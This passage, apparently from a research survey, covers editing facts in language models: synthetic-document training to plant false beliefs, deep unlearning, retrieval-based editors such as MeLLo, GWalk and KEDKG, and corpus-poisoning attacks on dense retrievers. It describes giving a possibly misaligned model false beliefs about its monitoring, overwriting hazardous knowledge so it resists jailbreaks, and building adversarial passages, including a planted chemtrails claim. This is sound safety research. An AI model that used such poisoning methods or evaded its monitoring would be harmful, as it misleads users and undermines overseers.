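They then tried a stricter probe on Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model. They used synthetic documents to train the model on 20 false and 20 true facts, and added 20 facts that it already knew. They fitted the probe to 59 of the 60 facts, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each fact. If such a probe can identify a false fact that it wasn't fitted to, the model's vectors must contain something that distinguishes false facts from true ones.

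| Kind of false fact | Example | How the fact held up after document training |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS | The stricter probe couldn't pick out any of these facts |
| Event before the data ends | Golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | The stricter probe missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Mostly survived challenges, but the stricter probe detected it |
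| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often failed under scrutiny, and the stricter probe detected it |

The first row is less impressive than it looks because the researchers chose surprising real events, so the model often rated the false versions as more likely even before training. A successful probe doesn't prove disbelief either. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probe may have detected that difference.

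The plausibility of the false answer, measured by the probability the model gave it before this training, explained about 60% of the variation between facts on most measures. Hase and colleagues cite the philosophers Quine and Ullian's "web of beliefs", in which core beliefs are harder to overturn than those at the edge. Claims about gravity are near the centre because thousands of other facts depend on them, and 40,000 documents can contradict only some of what the model has read.

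### Is it the length of training or the variety?

Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how varied the text was. When every document paraphrased the universe context, the model answered direct questions about as well as it did with varied documents, but it did much worse on indirect tasks such as making estimates and reasoning about consequences. Variety therefore seems to help the model apply a fact to related questions, while repetition alone mostly teaches the fact itself.

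This fits what happened with weight edits, where adding paraphrases of a new fact to MEMIT made most results worse, while adding other facts about the subject helped. It may also explain why fine-tuning did no better than editing in the earlier experiments, since those runs trained on a sentence or two about each fact.

More training text helped only up to a point. Models typically came to believe the false facts after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens, though more documents helped with the least plausible facts. Training repeatedly on 2,000 documents instead of once on 40,000 worked well for plausible facts, but for one egregious fact it produced only 50% belief, compared with 80%.

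The change to the weights could be surprisingly small. Slocum and colleagues normally trained add-on matrices of rank 64, which could each move a layer's outputs in up to 64 independent directions. Rank-one matrices, as narrow as ROME's update, did much worse after one pass through the documents but about as well after ten. A narrow change can therefore produce a belief that passes several tests of depth, which counts against the idea that narrow changes *necessarily* produce shortcuts. What the model trained on seems to matter more than the size of the change. However, this experiment didn't confine the change to a small part of the network as ROME does, so it doesn't settle whether local edits "hard code" a fact.

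The comparison put AlphaEdit at some disadvantage, because it needs a short subject and a short object, while these facts were whole narratives. The researchers split each description into single sentences, but a claim such as the 52–48% result of a 2022 Kansas abortion vote is hard to shorten. Without context, the model can't connect "the amendment" to the right vote. With too much, the key represents the surrounding words as well as the subject. Adding many more rewordings of each claim didn't reliably help. AlphaEdit might do better on simple facts, such as the name of a new Prime Minister, although its results on multi-hop questions were modest even there.

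Document training costs far more than an edit. Each fact took about 20 million tokens of generated text, which cost about $80 to produce with Claude 3.5 Haiku or $16 with a cheaper model, not including training. That might be reasonable for a few important facts, but not for thousands of routine updates.

### Side effects on other beliefs

A model trained on 40,000 documents about one subject tends to bring that subject up. One model was trained on the false claim that an ALS drug called Relyvrio had excellent trial results. When a user asked what to consider when choosing a career in healthcare policy, it used Relyvrio as an example. Slocum and colleagues reduced this by mixing in an equal number of ordinary web pages and starting each synthetic document with a tag that the model wasn't trained to predict. The model then learned to associate the subject with the tag and mentioned it less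 often when the tag was absent. But it often still revealed the false fact when asked whether it held any surprising beliefs.

Locality also suffered in smaller experiments described in an online post, *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* The post used probes to check whether training on "a new planet was discovered in 2025" also made a model more confident that astronomy textbooks would change in 2026. According to the post, training a model with 3 billion weights consistently moved related beliefs in the expected direction, but it also changed control beliefs that should have stayed the same. In a model with 8 billion weights, the control beliefs were more stable, but the related ones didn't always update. Weight editors face the same trade-off between spreading a fact too far and not far enough.

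Distance from the training topics seems to matter even when training changes opinions rather than facts. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on liberal or conservative conversations and found that their opinions shifted less on questions further from those topics, although the shift still affected a later task about gender bias.

Labelling the documents as false did little to stop a model from believing them. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice weakened belief only in the egregious facts. Training prevented belief in all the facts only when it used chats that told the model to pretend the facts were true. The model apparently learned to pretend in those chats and stopped afterwards.

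### Do new facts survive later training?

Developers usually keep training a model after adding a fact. *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models* (2024), from the Princeton group where Zhong did his PhD, measures how much a model forgets during that later training. A factoid is a fact triple written as a prompt and an answer. The model first learns a set of factoids, then trains on other data in one or more stages. The paper measures forgetting as the drop in the share of factoids the model answers exactly right.

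The paper builds its sets only from unfamiliar factoids, which the model doesn't already answer correctly. As with MQuAKE's false facts, the model can't answer these from earlier knowledge. They also disrupt a model more than familiar ones do, which makes forgetting easier to see.

The tests by Wang's and Slocum's teams mostly examined models soon after document training had taught them the false fact, so they give little evidence of whether the belief would last through further training. A model might keep the belief when someone argues against it but lose it after another month of training, because training changes the weights and an argument doesn't. This was already a serious problem for weight edits, where later edits erased earlier ones.

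There is some evidence that what a model learns from documents can still influence it after further training, although it concerns values rather than facts. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a Model Spec, a written statement of how a model should behave, and then gave them identical further training. Models trained on documents about different specifications could end up with different values. But the later training was meant to build on those documents, whereas a new fact about a Prime Minister would have to persist through training on unrelated text.

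### Deleting a fact that other facts imply

Removing a fact raises the same question about consequences in reverse. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes superficial unlearning, which removes only the target fact, from deep unlearning, which also prevents anyone from deducing it from what remains. If K is the set of facts a model holds, U the set that a method removes and R a set of logical rules, then the removal of a fact k is deep when

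k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

Here K \ U contains the facts that remain, and Ω adds everything that follows from them by the rules.

Suppose a model holds three facts: Anna is Ben's mother, Carl is Ben's father, and Anna is Carl's wife. Suppose also that, by one of the rules, a father's wife is the child's mother. Deleting only the first fact is superficial, because the other two imply it. To delete it deeply, a developer must also remove at least one of the other two. Removing both would delete more than necessary, so the paper also defines a minimal form of deep unlearning.

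The request to forget who Ben's mother is doesn't determine which of the other two facts should be removed. This is the problem of many possible worlds that Hase and colleagues describe, except that here the developer can choose the option that does the least damage.

Related facts often suggest a deleted fact without strictly implying it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) gives the example of removing the fact that someone is a company's chief executive. The model may still contain the facts that this person oversees operations, attends board meetings and signs executive decisions, which together make the deleted fact likely. The paper therefore proposes using a strong language model as an adversary to judge whether the deleted fact can still be inferred.

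*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) proposes DUMIC, a method that looks for the smallest cut in the network of supporting facts that blocks the routes back to the target. In the family example, cutting either of the two links would be enough, since the deduction requires both. The paper notes that searching only the entities named in the target fact can miss routes, and that removing supporting knowledge without limit badly damages the model's general ability.

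### Removing hazardous knowledge

Wang and colleagues propose document training as a way to remove dangerous knowledge by overwriting it with false information. In their experiment, models trained on false accounts of hazardous topics almost always gave the false version, even in response to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The models' other abilities were unaffected. The result is promising as a defense against people who can only send the model messages.

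The gravity case suggests that a model that gives a false answer when asked directly may still recognise the true one when shown both, so a user with several possible recipes might ask the model to choose between them. Facts that rest on basic science are also the most likely to resist overwriting, and much dangerous knowledge probably rests on it too. False details about an obscure procedure should be easier to plant than a false account of ordinary chemistry, but a capable model could use ordinary chemistry to work out that the details are wrong.

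Anyone with the weights could also train the model further, which might bring the old knowledge back. A convincing test of removal would therefore include further training, direct questions, jailbreaks, deduction from related facts, and a choice between true and false accounts.

Other safety uses need a less thorough change in belief. Wang and colleagues suggest giving a possibly misaligned model false beliefs about how closely its developers monitor it, so that it is easier to control. They argue that making the model less certain of its situation would be enough. But they say developers would need to resolve technical and ethical questions before using the method on deployed models.

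## Does it work better to keep new facts outside the model?

Keeping new facts outside the model works better for multi-hop questions, especially when many facts need to change. In a 2025 test with more than 6,000 edited cases, a model that looked up its edits in an outside store answered 74% of the questions correctly, compared with 7% after weight editing with MEND. But results vary widely between systems, and a model with an outside store still has the old facts in its weights.

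An outside store is also much cheaper than training on synthetic documents, because adding a fact takes one sentence and no training.

### How MeLLo answers a question

Zexuan Zhong and colleagues proposed such a system, MeLLo (Memory-based Editing for Large Language Models), in the paper that introduced MQuAKE. MeLLo does not change the model's weights. It uses a template to turn each edit into a sentence, such as "Jared Kushner is a citizen of Canada". A retriever, a model that finds the stored text closest in meaning to a query, then turns each sentence into a vector and adds it to an index.

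MeLLo answers a multi-hop question in a loop:

1. The model writes a subquestion that covers one hop.
2. It drafts an answer from its own knowledge.
3. The retriever takes the subquestion and returns the closest stored edit.
4. The model checks whether the edit contradicts the draft. If it does, the model adopts the edit's answer. Otherwise it keeps the draft.
5. The model writes the next subquestion, using the answer it has just settled on, or gives the final answer.

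The model learns this routine from four worked examples in its prompt. One illustration asks for the capital of the country where Ivanka Trump's husband holds citizenship:

| Subquestion | Model's draft | Closest stored edit | Answer kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is Ivanka Trump's spouse? | Jared Kushner | David Cameron is married to Samantha Cameron | Jared Kushner |
| What is the country of citizenship of Jared Kushner? | United States | Jared Kushner is a citizen of Canada | Canada |
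| What is the capital city of Canada? | Ottawa | The capital city of United States is Seattle | Ottawa |

The final answer is Ottawa. The retriever always returns an edit, even when none is relevant, so the model had to reject two of the three edits. A model that missed the edit about Kushner would have continued with the United States and probably answered "Seattle".

MeLLo avoids both problems that seem to make weight edits fail. The model writes Kushner's name before it needs his citizenship, so it doesn't have to work out who he is before a particular layer runs. And since nobody has trained the model to say "Canada", it isn't pushed to give that answer instead of "Ottawa".

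### What MeLLo achieved, and where it lost answers

The table gives multi-hop accuracy from the corrected version of the paper. The models edited with MEMIT and MEND wrote out their steps.

| Model and method | False facts, 1 case | False facts, 3,000 cases | Real changes, 1 case | Real changes, 1,868 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 11.8% | 5.4% | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-J, MEND | 11.7% | 6.1% | 38.2% | 4.6% |
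| GPT-J, MeLLo | 38.9% | 14.2% | 85.9% | 30.7% |
| Vicuna-7B, MeLLo | 38.7% | 10.0% | 84.4% | 51.3% |
| GPT-3.5, MeLLo | 52.1% | 30.9% | 91.1% | 85.5% |

When tested on one case at a time, GPT-J with MeLLo scored almost as well on the edited questions as it had on the original ones without any edits (39.5%). MeLLo's score was roughly three times MEMIT's, but only about twice that of ROME, the best weight-based method, which reached 19.9% on the same cases.

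MeLLo also works with models whose weights are private, such as OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which no outside developer could edit with ROME or MEMIT.

Accuracy fell as the store grew, and most of the decline came from the retriever. Each case depends on one to four edits, and the system has to find all of them. Zexuan Zhong and colleagues measured how often it did so with GPT-3.5. The last row divides accuracy by complete retrieval, which gives the highest share of those cases the model could have answered correctly:

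| Cases stored | 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All needed edits retrieved | 88.1% | 68.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% |
| Correct answers | 52.1% | 35.3% | 31.8% | 30.9% |
| Highest possible accuracy after complete retrieval | 59% | 52% | 51% | 52% |

(The paper's appendix gives 73.1% for this share, which is inconsistent with its own table.) The last row hardly changes from 100 cases to 3,000, which suggests that the growing store mainly hurt retrieval. But GPT-3.5 also failed at least 41% of the cases for which it had every edit it needed, even with only one case stored. In those cases it may have split the question badly, missed a contradiction, accepted an irrelevant edit or lacked an ordinary fact.

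On real changes, GPT-3.5 lost less than six points between the smallest store and the largest, partly because the store stayed small. According to *PokeMQA*, the whole set of real changes contains only 96 different edits, compared with 2,786 in the original 3,000-case subset of false facts. GPT-J used the same retriever but fell from 85.9% to 30.7%, so it probably wrote worse subquestions or was worse at rejecting irrelevant edits.

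### Right answers by the wrong route

GPT-J's 85.9% on real changes is suspiciously high, since the unedited model scored only 46.8% on these questions. Writing subquestions probably helped, but the model may also have used a shortcut. When the store holds a single edit, the retriever returns it at every step. If the new object is also the final answer, the model can copy it without following the chain.

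*PokeMQA* tested for this with its hop-wise measure, which also checks the intermediate answers. With one case stored, LLaMA-2-7B with MeLLo scored 97.7% on real changes by the usual measure and 0.21% by the hop-wise one. GPT-3.5 scored 88.1% and 52.8%. *PokeMQA* concludes from a reading of the outputs that MeLLo solved most of these questions through shortcuts. It also notes that the weaker model scored higher on the usual measure, which would be odd if that score reflected reasoning.

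The 0.21% may exaggerate the problem, because the hop-wise measure works only if the program can read each intermediate answer from the model's text. In *Knowledge Editing with Dynamic Knowledge Graphs for Multi-Hop Question Answering*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) cite another team's run that scored 65.8% and 55.3% with the same model, method and test. The large difference suggests that MeLLo's score depends heavily on how a team sets up the prompt and reads the output.

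### Taking the check away from the model

MeLLo prompts one model to split questions, answer them and spot contradictions. *PokeMQA* argues that this is too much for a handful of examples to teach, and leaves spotting contradictions to a separate "scope detector", which estimates the probability g(t, q) that a subquestion q asks about the fact in a stored sentence t.

Two small classifiers check which stored sentences match a subquestion. The first turns each sentence and the subquestion into separate vectors and compares them, which quickly rules out most of the store. The second reads each remaining sentence together with the subquestion, which is slower but more accurate. If no sentence is a likely match, the model answers from its own knowledge without being given an irrelevant edit.

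Training minimises the loss −log g(t, q) − log(1 − g(t, q′)), where q is a question that the sentence t answers and q′ is a question about another edit. The loss falls as the detector g scores the matching pair (t, q) closer to 1 and the mismatched pair (t, q′) closer to 0.

With GPT-3.5, the second classifier raised hop-wise accuracy from 33.8% to 39.8% when all 3,000 cases were stored, but it made almost no difference when only one was stored.

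### When the model steps over an edit

A better check can't help if the model never generates the subquestion that an edit answers. Wang, Chen and colleagues give the example of a question about the continent on which the writer of "1984", George Orwell, died. One edit changes Orwell's place of death to Bucharest, and another moves Bucharest to North America, so the expected answer is North America.

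With MeLLo, the model correctly identified Orwell, then generated the question "In which continent did George Orwell die?" and drafted the answer "Europe". The retriever returned the edit about Bucharest, but the model had learned that Bucharest is in Europe, so it found no contradiction. It missed the second edit because it never generated a question about where Bucharest is.

Another question is which country invented the sport of the basketball player Tyronn Lue. The edits make him a flanker (a rugby position), link flankers to cricket, and change cricket's country of origin to the Netherlands. With MeLLo, the model skipped his position, gave his sport as basketball, and answered "the United States". Few people would have asked about his position either, since the question doesn't mention it. Skipping an edit can therefore be a sensible way to read a question, even though the test counts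 it as a failure.

Their method, DeepEdit, lets the stored edits themselves become steps in the reasoning:

1. The model writes the next step from its own knowledge.
2. The program retrieves several stored edits that are close to that step.
3. The model checks each candidate, including its own step, against four constraints. A step must not repeat an earlier one, must follow from the step before it, must not conflict with a stored edit, and must bear on the question.
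4. The program continues from the best surviving candidate. It prefers stored edits to the model's own step, and closer edits to more distant ones.

If a path doesn't lead to an answer, the program can go back and try another candidate, and it stops once the model finds one. In the Orwell case, this produced the steps Orwell, Bucharest and North America.

With 100 cases stored, GPT-3.5 scored 47.2% with DeepEdit and 29.9% with MeLLo. (Wang, Chen and colleagues counted only the first of MQuAKE's three wordings of each question, so their scores for MeLLo are lower than the original ones.) On their 429 hard cases, in which all four hops are edited, DeepEdit scored 51.3% and MeLLo 3.7%. This is partly because DeepEdit gives edits priority over the model's own knowledge. That helps when every hop is edited, but the result is weak evidence about ordinary questions, where most hops aren't.

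DeepEdit depends on the accuracy of the model's checks. GPT-3.5 got more than 90% of them right, and LLaMA-2-7B got around 80%. If errors on the four checks were independent, a good step would pass all of them about 66% of the time at 90% accuracy and 41% of the time at 80%. That may be why DeepEdit hardly improved on MeLLo with LLaMA-2 once the store held all 3,000 cases (11.2% versus 10.8%).

### Storing facts as a graph

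Edits also go out of date. After Sunak left office, a developer using MeLLo would add a sentence naming his successor. Unless someone deleted the old sentence, both would match a question about the Prime Minister, and the retriever might return either.

KEDKG, the method of Lu and colleagues, stores edits as a knowledge graph, a network in which each fact links a subject to an object through a named relation. A new edit replaces any old one with the same subject and relation. KEDKG also links different names for the same thing, such as "United States" and "U.S.", and can extract several facts from one sentence. From the edit "The author of Misery is Richard Dawkins", it extracts both the book's author and a notable work by Dawkins.

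A separately trained model splits a question into all its subquestions at once, leaving blanks for answers not yet found. Two classifiers then identify the subject of each subquestion and the matching relation in the graph. If the subject isn't in the graph, or no relation reaches a probability of 0.5, the main model answers by itself.

The table compares three methods on the original subset of false facts. When the edits from all cases are stored together, some clash, making about a third of the listed answers wrong, so even a perfect method would score about 67%.

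| Model and method | 1 case: accuracy | 1 case: hop-wise | All cases: accuracy | All cases: hop-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, MeLLo | 33.6% | 9.9% | 17.3% | 9.9% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, PokeMQA | 44.1% | 30.6% | 32.8% | 23.9% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, KEDKG | 66.8% | 63.7% | 48.3% | 43.9% |
| GPT-3.5, MeLLo | 57.4% | 28.8% | 35.3% | 25.3% |
| GPT-3.5, PokeMQA | 67.3% | 56.4% | 45.9% | 39.8% |
| GPT-3.5, KEDKG | 68.0% | 65.3% | 49.1% | 43.2% |

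The choice of main model hardly mattered with KEDKG, because the trained components handled most of the task. Lu and colleagues trained those components on MQuAKE's full set of 9,218 counterfactual cases and tested on the 3,000-case subset. They state that the two sets don't overlap, but the 3,000 cases came from the 9,218, so unless Lu and colleagues removed them before training, KEDKG was trained on its test questions.

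GWalk, from Shaochen Zhong and colleagues, also uses a graph but requires no training. The model turns the question into a starting subject and a list of relations. For the official language of the country where Karl Alvarez is a citizen, the subject is "Karl Alvarez" and the relations are "citizenship" and "official language". For each relation, the program searches the graph for the current subject and that relation. If it finds both, it takes the stored object as the answer, and otherwise the model supplies its own. Either answer becomes the next subject.

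GWalk matches the subject before the relation, which prevents a common mistake. When a model using MeLLo queried for Twitter's CEO, the retriever returned an edit about the wrong company, that the CEO of CBS Corporation was Steve Jobs. GWalk found the stored edit for Twitter. In another case, a model using MeLLo correctly gave India as the origin of the film "Premam", then switched to Poland after retrieving an edit about Carnatic music. GWalk found no edit about the film, so the model kept "India".

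### The re-run on repaired questions

Shaochen Zhong and colleagues then compared these systems on their repaired version of MQuAKE. The table gives results with 1,000 of the 3,000 counterfactual cases edited, with accuracy on edited cases before accuracy on unedited ones:

| Model | MeLLo | DeepEdit | GWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 8.0% / 18.0% | under 1% overall | 54.4% / 58.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 17.8% / 15.6% | under 1% overall | 51.5% / 60.0% |
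| Llama-3-8B | 3.0% / under 1% | 15.1% / 15.0% | 74.2% / 76.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | under 1% overall | 10.0% / 12.8% | 74.6% / 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.9% / 40.9% | 6.3% / 31.9% | 68.4% / 63.4% |

Shaochen Zhong and colleagues think that the models scoring below 1% failed to follow the format of the examples and often wrote irrelevant text, so those scores don't show that the models lacked the facts. MeLLo did worse with Llama 3.1 than with the older Vicuna, although its designers had found that it worked particularly well with strong models. Its hand-written prompt may suit some models and not others, and Zexuan Zhong and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that new tasks need new prompts.

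An outside store can hurt performance on unedited cases. Qwen2.5 answered 63.4% of these questions with GWalk but only 40.9% with MeLLo, so with MeLLo it failed many questions that it had the knowledge to answer. The MeLLo score was almost the same (40.6%) when the store held the edits from just one case, which suggests that the problem is more MeLLo's procedure than the size of the store.

The problem is even clearer with Mistral on real changes. With 100 cases edited, Mistral correctly answered 59.0% of the edited cases and 7.5% of the unedited ones using MeLLo, compared with 47.0% and 45.7% using GWalk. A developer who tested only the edited facts would have chosen MeLLo, and Mistral would then have answered most users' questions incorrectly.

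A stronger model loses less accuracy when the stored edits are irrelevant. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 with a store in which no edit affected the question. Its accuracy was 55.7% without a store, 54.2% with MeLLo and 55.5% with DeepEdit. On CounterFact's questions about similar subjects, LLaMA-2-7B scored 85.3% unedited, 82.7% with MeLLo, 80.9% after MEMIT edits and 57.8% after MEND edits. Leaving the weights unchanged therefore protects other facts fairly well, but the system around the model can still make its answers less accurate.

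### Do these methods exploit quirks of MQuAKE?

In their abstract, Shaochen Zhong and colleagues say that many methods "try to overfit" MQuAKE by exploiting its peculiarities. They are more careful in the body of the paper, where they point to GLAME and PokeMQA. GLAME consults Wikidata, the source of MQuAKE's facts. PokeMQA's detector was trained on thousands of MQuAKE cases outside the test subset, and because MQuAKE has only 37 relations, the training and test questions resemble each other. Zhong and colleagues leave open whether either method gained an unfair advantage.

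Its own results suggest that PokeMQA did. With Vicuna, PokeMQA answered 30.8% of the edited cases in the training split and 3.3% in the test split. The test cases were also harder, since the score of GWalk, which had no training, fell from 62.1% to 44.6%. But GWalk lost less than a third of its score, while PokeMQA lost nine tenths. PokeMQA's designers had removed training edits with the same subject and relation as any test fact, which stops the detector from memorising answers but doesn't make the training and test questions less alike.

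GWalk also has this problem. It turns a question into a path of relations, and Zexuan Zhong and colleagues generated MQuAKE's questions from such paths. A user might instead ask which of two prime ministers served longer, a question that doesn't follow a single path.

GWalk also did well on RippleEdits. LLaMA-2-7B with GWalk answered 76–88% of its two-hop questions with one edit stored, against 16–50% after a ROME edit. But RippleEdits also draws its facts from Wikidata triples, so it isn't a very different test.

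### How much of the 2023 gap remains?

The gap depends on how many edits a developer makes. With one counterfactual case and LLaMA-2-7B, *PokeMQA* reports 28.2% for fine-tuning and 33.6% for MeLLo. With 100 cases edited together, fine-tuning fell to 2.4%. The best weight-based method, MEMIT, scored 9.4%, while MeLLo scored 20.0% and PokeMQA 37.3%.

For a single edit, a developer may not need a retriever. When the edit was in the first hop of RippleEdits questions about popular subjects, LLaMA-2-7B got 85.1% right with the new fact placed in its prompt and 85.7% with GWalk. When the edit was in the second hop, the scores were 67.6% and 81.8%.

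Putting the edits in the prompt doesn't scale well. When Wang, Chen and colleagues did this with the edits from 100 MQuAKE cases, GPT-3.5's accuracy was 16.1%, compared with 29.9% for MeLLo. In the 2025 re-run, long lists of edits often exhausted the computer's memory.

On the re-run's 6,334 cases without clashes, with every case edited, MeLLo no longer beat MEND on Vicuna, scoring 6.8% against MEND's 7.2%. GWalk scored 56.6% on the same model. On Llama-3-8B, GWalk scored 74.2% and MEND 7.4%. The advantage of storing facts outside the model over writing them into its weights had therefore grown, but only with GWalk, the better-designed store.

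The re-run left out newer weight editors such as AlphaEdit and EtCon. EtCon's 24% on two-hop questions after 1,000 edits was measured on different cases and with a different way of asking, so the real gap between it and GWalk could be smaller or larger than the difference in their scores. The models in the re-run also had only 7 or 8 billion weights. Larger models that already reason step by step should be better at following the required format and rejecting irrelevant edits, but that wouldn't help when the retriever misses the right edit or the model never generates the question that would find it.

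An outside store also requires more computation when the model answers questions. A weight edit adds none once it is made, but MeLLo needs a subquestion, a draft answer, a search and a check for every hop of every question, including the many that no edit affects.

### Is this editing at all?

Zexuan Zhong and colleagues define editing as returning an edited model. MeLLo meets this definition only if "model" includes the store and the prompt. It leaves the network unchanged, so anyone who runs the network without the store gets the old answer.

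One reason to call it editing anyway is that users see only the answers. Researchers have long measured what a model knows by its output, and by that standard a system that answers "Ottawa" has learned the edit. The store also lets a developer correct or withdraw a fact at once, which is much harder with weights. (The same openness lets an intruder plant false facts, as *PokeMQA* warns.)

Weight editing isn't clearly better than MeLLo at removing the old fact, because old facts can resurface after an edit. If keeping the old fact somewhere in the network disqualifies MeLLo, it may also disqualify weight-editing methods such as ROME.

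The argument against calling this editing is that the old facts still affect everything the model does without using the store. In the Orwell example, the store contained the right edit, but the model's old facts placed Bucharest in Europe, so it detected no conflict and stopped searching.

The difference also shows when a new fact matters to a task that doesn't mention it. A model trained on synthetic documents used the false baking temperature when planning a bakery's maintenance budget. With MeLLo, the model would have to generate a question about baking temperatures while planning the budget, or the retriever would have to connect the two. Prompted models also managed such tasks, but the false fact was in their prompt from the start.

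That limitation may not matter much when the new fact is a change of Prime Minister, because most questions that depend on it can be traced to the office in a few clear steps. It matters far more when the aim is to remove dangerous knowledge, because an external store can change the model's answers but can't remove anything from its weights.

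## Can an outside store of facts be trusted?

Users can trust an outside store only as far as they can trust whoever adds text to it. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* that ten passages planted among 2.7 million came up in the search results for 98% of questions the attacker had never seen. The test used Contriever, the same retriever MeLLo uses. Later attacks made language models repeat the planted text, and Zhong then helped design a defence that provably limits what a few bad passages can do. But the defence needs several sources for each fact, and a store of edits usually has only one.

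### Why one passage can match many questions

A dense retriever uses neural networks to turn every passage and every question into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for its meaning. The score of a passage p for a question q is usually the inner product of the two embeddings:

sim(q, p) = E_q(q)ᵀE_p(p)

The networks E_q and E_p embed questions and passages, respectively. A passage's score is the dot product of its embedding and the question's, and the retriever returns the k passages with the highest scores.

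The inner product rises when two embeddings point in more similar directions, but it also rises when either of them gets longer. In a small example, embeddings have two numbers each, and two unrelated questions have the embeddings (1,0) and (0,1):

| Passage | Embedding | Score on question A (1,0) | Score on question B (0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About A | (0.9,0.2) | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| About B | (0.2,0.9) | 0.2 | 0.9 |
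| Planted | (2,2) | 2 | 2 |
| Planted, shortened to length 1 | (0.7,0.7) | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The planted passage ranks above both relevant passages because its embedding is about three times as long as theirs, even though it isn't especially close to either question in direction.

An attacker can aim one passage a at n questions by working with their average embedding q̄, because the average score equals the score on the average:

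(1/n) Σ E_q(qᵢ)ᵀE_p(a) = q̄ᵀE_p(a)

The embeddings of questions about unrelated subjects seem to share a component, perhaps only because they are all questions, and a passage can match that component. If question embeddings pointed evenly in all directions, their average q̄ would be close to zero and no passage could score well on all of them.

Some items, called hubs, match many queries even without an attacker. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) compared natural hubs with deliberate ones in a system that finds images from captions. The most common natural hub was the top result for 102 of 25,000 test captions. A single image that the researchers had altered, using only 100 random captions, was the top result for more than 21,000. Text is harder to alter than an image because an attacker has to swap whole words instead of slightly adjusting pixels.

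### Zhong's corpus poisoning attack

Zhong's team considered an attacker who can add passages to an open collection such as Wikipedia or Reddit but can't change the retriever. The attacker knows the retriever's weights and has a set of sample questions. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) points out that these questions are a complete training set, which a real attacker might not have.

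The researchers sorted the sample questions into groups. For each group, they took one ordinary passage and changed its words to raise its average score on those questions. The resulting passages read as nonsense with a few relevant words. For example, a passage aimed at basketball questions contains "rookie", "bulls" and "baskets" among words like "oblast" and "cinematography".

They then tested the attack on questions they hadn't used to build the passages. It counted as a success if at least one planted passage appeared in the top 20 results. The table gives the success rate on Natural Questions, a set of questions with answers in Wikipedia, when the collection held about 2.7 million genuine passages:

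| Retriever | 1 planted | 10 planted | 50 planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Contriever, fine-tuned on web-search questions | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0% | 10.6% | 28.3% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% |
| ColBERT | 0.1% | 3.0% | 11.5% |

With 500 planted passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, the attack succeeded on at least half the questions for every retriever tested. The team didn't test ColBERT with that many. ColBERT gives each text several embeddings instead of one, so changing a single word affects its scores less. With 50 planted passages, making them longer raised the attack's success rate against ColBERT from 11.5% to 20.1%.

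Passages built from Natural Questions also worked in other subject areas. When the team planted 50 of them in other collections that Contriever searched, the attack succeeded on 94.1% of questions about finance, 90.0% about COVID research and 97.2% from Quora. It did worst on the two smallest collections, one of arguments (69.6%) and one of scientific papers (76.1%), so its success didn't depend on planted passages making up a large share of the text.

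Many of the passages acted as hubs, matching questions unlike those they were built for. In a further test, Zhong and colleagues planted only one passage for each question, the one built for the most similar group of sample questions. The success rate on the scientific papers fell from 76.1% to 28.6%, so most of the original success there came from passages built for other groups.

An attacker could also use such passages to spread a message. The team built passages that began with a false claim that the government was poisoning people with chemtrails. One passage reached the top 20 for 11.7% of questions, and a set of ten did so for 59.6%.

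### What resisted the attack

BM25, an older search method that scores passages by the words they share with the question, returned no planted passage for any question. The team also built passages to raise BM25's scores, but these only repeated common words, such as "what" 50 times, and didn't work either.

Passages built for one retriever also rarely worked on another. Even between Contriever and its fine-tuned version, success was below 0.5%. In 2023 an attacker therefore needed the weights of the target retriever. Contriever's weights are public, so this requirement protects only systems with a private retriever.

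Zhong's team suggested two simple defences. The first uses a small language model, GPT-2, to measure how likely each passage's wording is. It separated ten planted passages from genuine ones almost perfectly, because the planted ones were nonsense. The second caps the length of every passage's embedding. In the example above, shortening the planted embedding to length 1 cuts its scores from 2 to 0.7, and the relevant passages rank above it again.

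With a suitable cap, the attack's success rate on Contriever fell from 99.4% to 0.6%, but ordinary search accuracy also fell, from 56.7% to 53.4%. Zhong's team warned that later attackers might get past both defences by writing fluent passages or targeting a narrower set of questions.

### Do newer retrievers hold up better?

*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) tests retrievers built from large language models in the same way. The attack's success varied substantially with the retriever, the dataset and the number of planted passages, so a newer retriever isn't necessarily safer.

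*TROPT* (2026) tested the narrower attack that Zhong's team had warned about. It planted ten passages aimed at questions about Harry Potter in a collection of 8 million. The ten passages were built from 61 questions, and at least one reached the top ten for most of another 62 questions on the topic. They were optimised for cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of embeddings, so a cap on embedding length probably wouldn't stop them. The paper also reports attacks on commercial embedding models through their public interfaces, without access to their weights.

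### What this means for MeLLo

The paper that introduced MeLLo says its retriever is the pretrained Contriever model, the most vulnerable one in the table. Zhong's team didn't test the attack on a store of edits, where conditions are different. MeLLo's store holds at most a few thousand short sentences and MeLLo uses only the closest one, whereas the attack was measured on the top 20 results from millions of passages.

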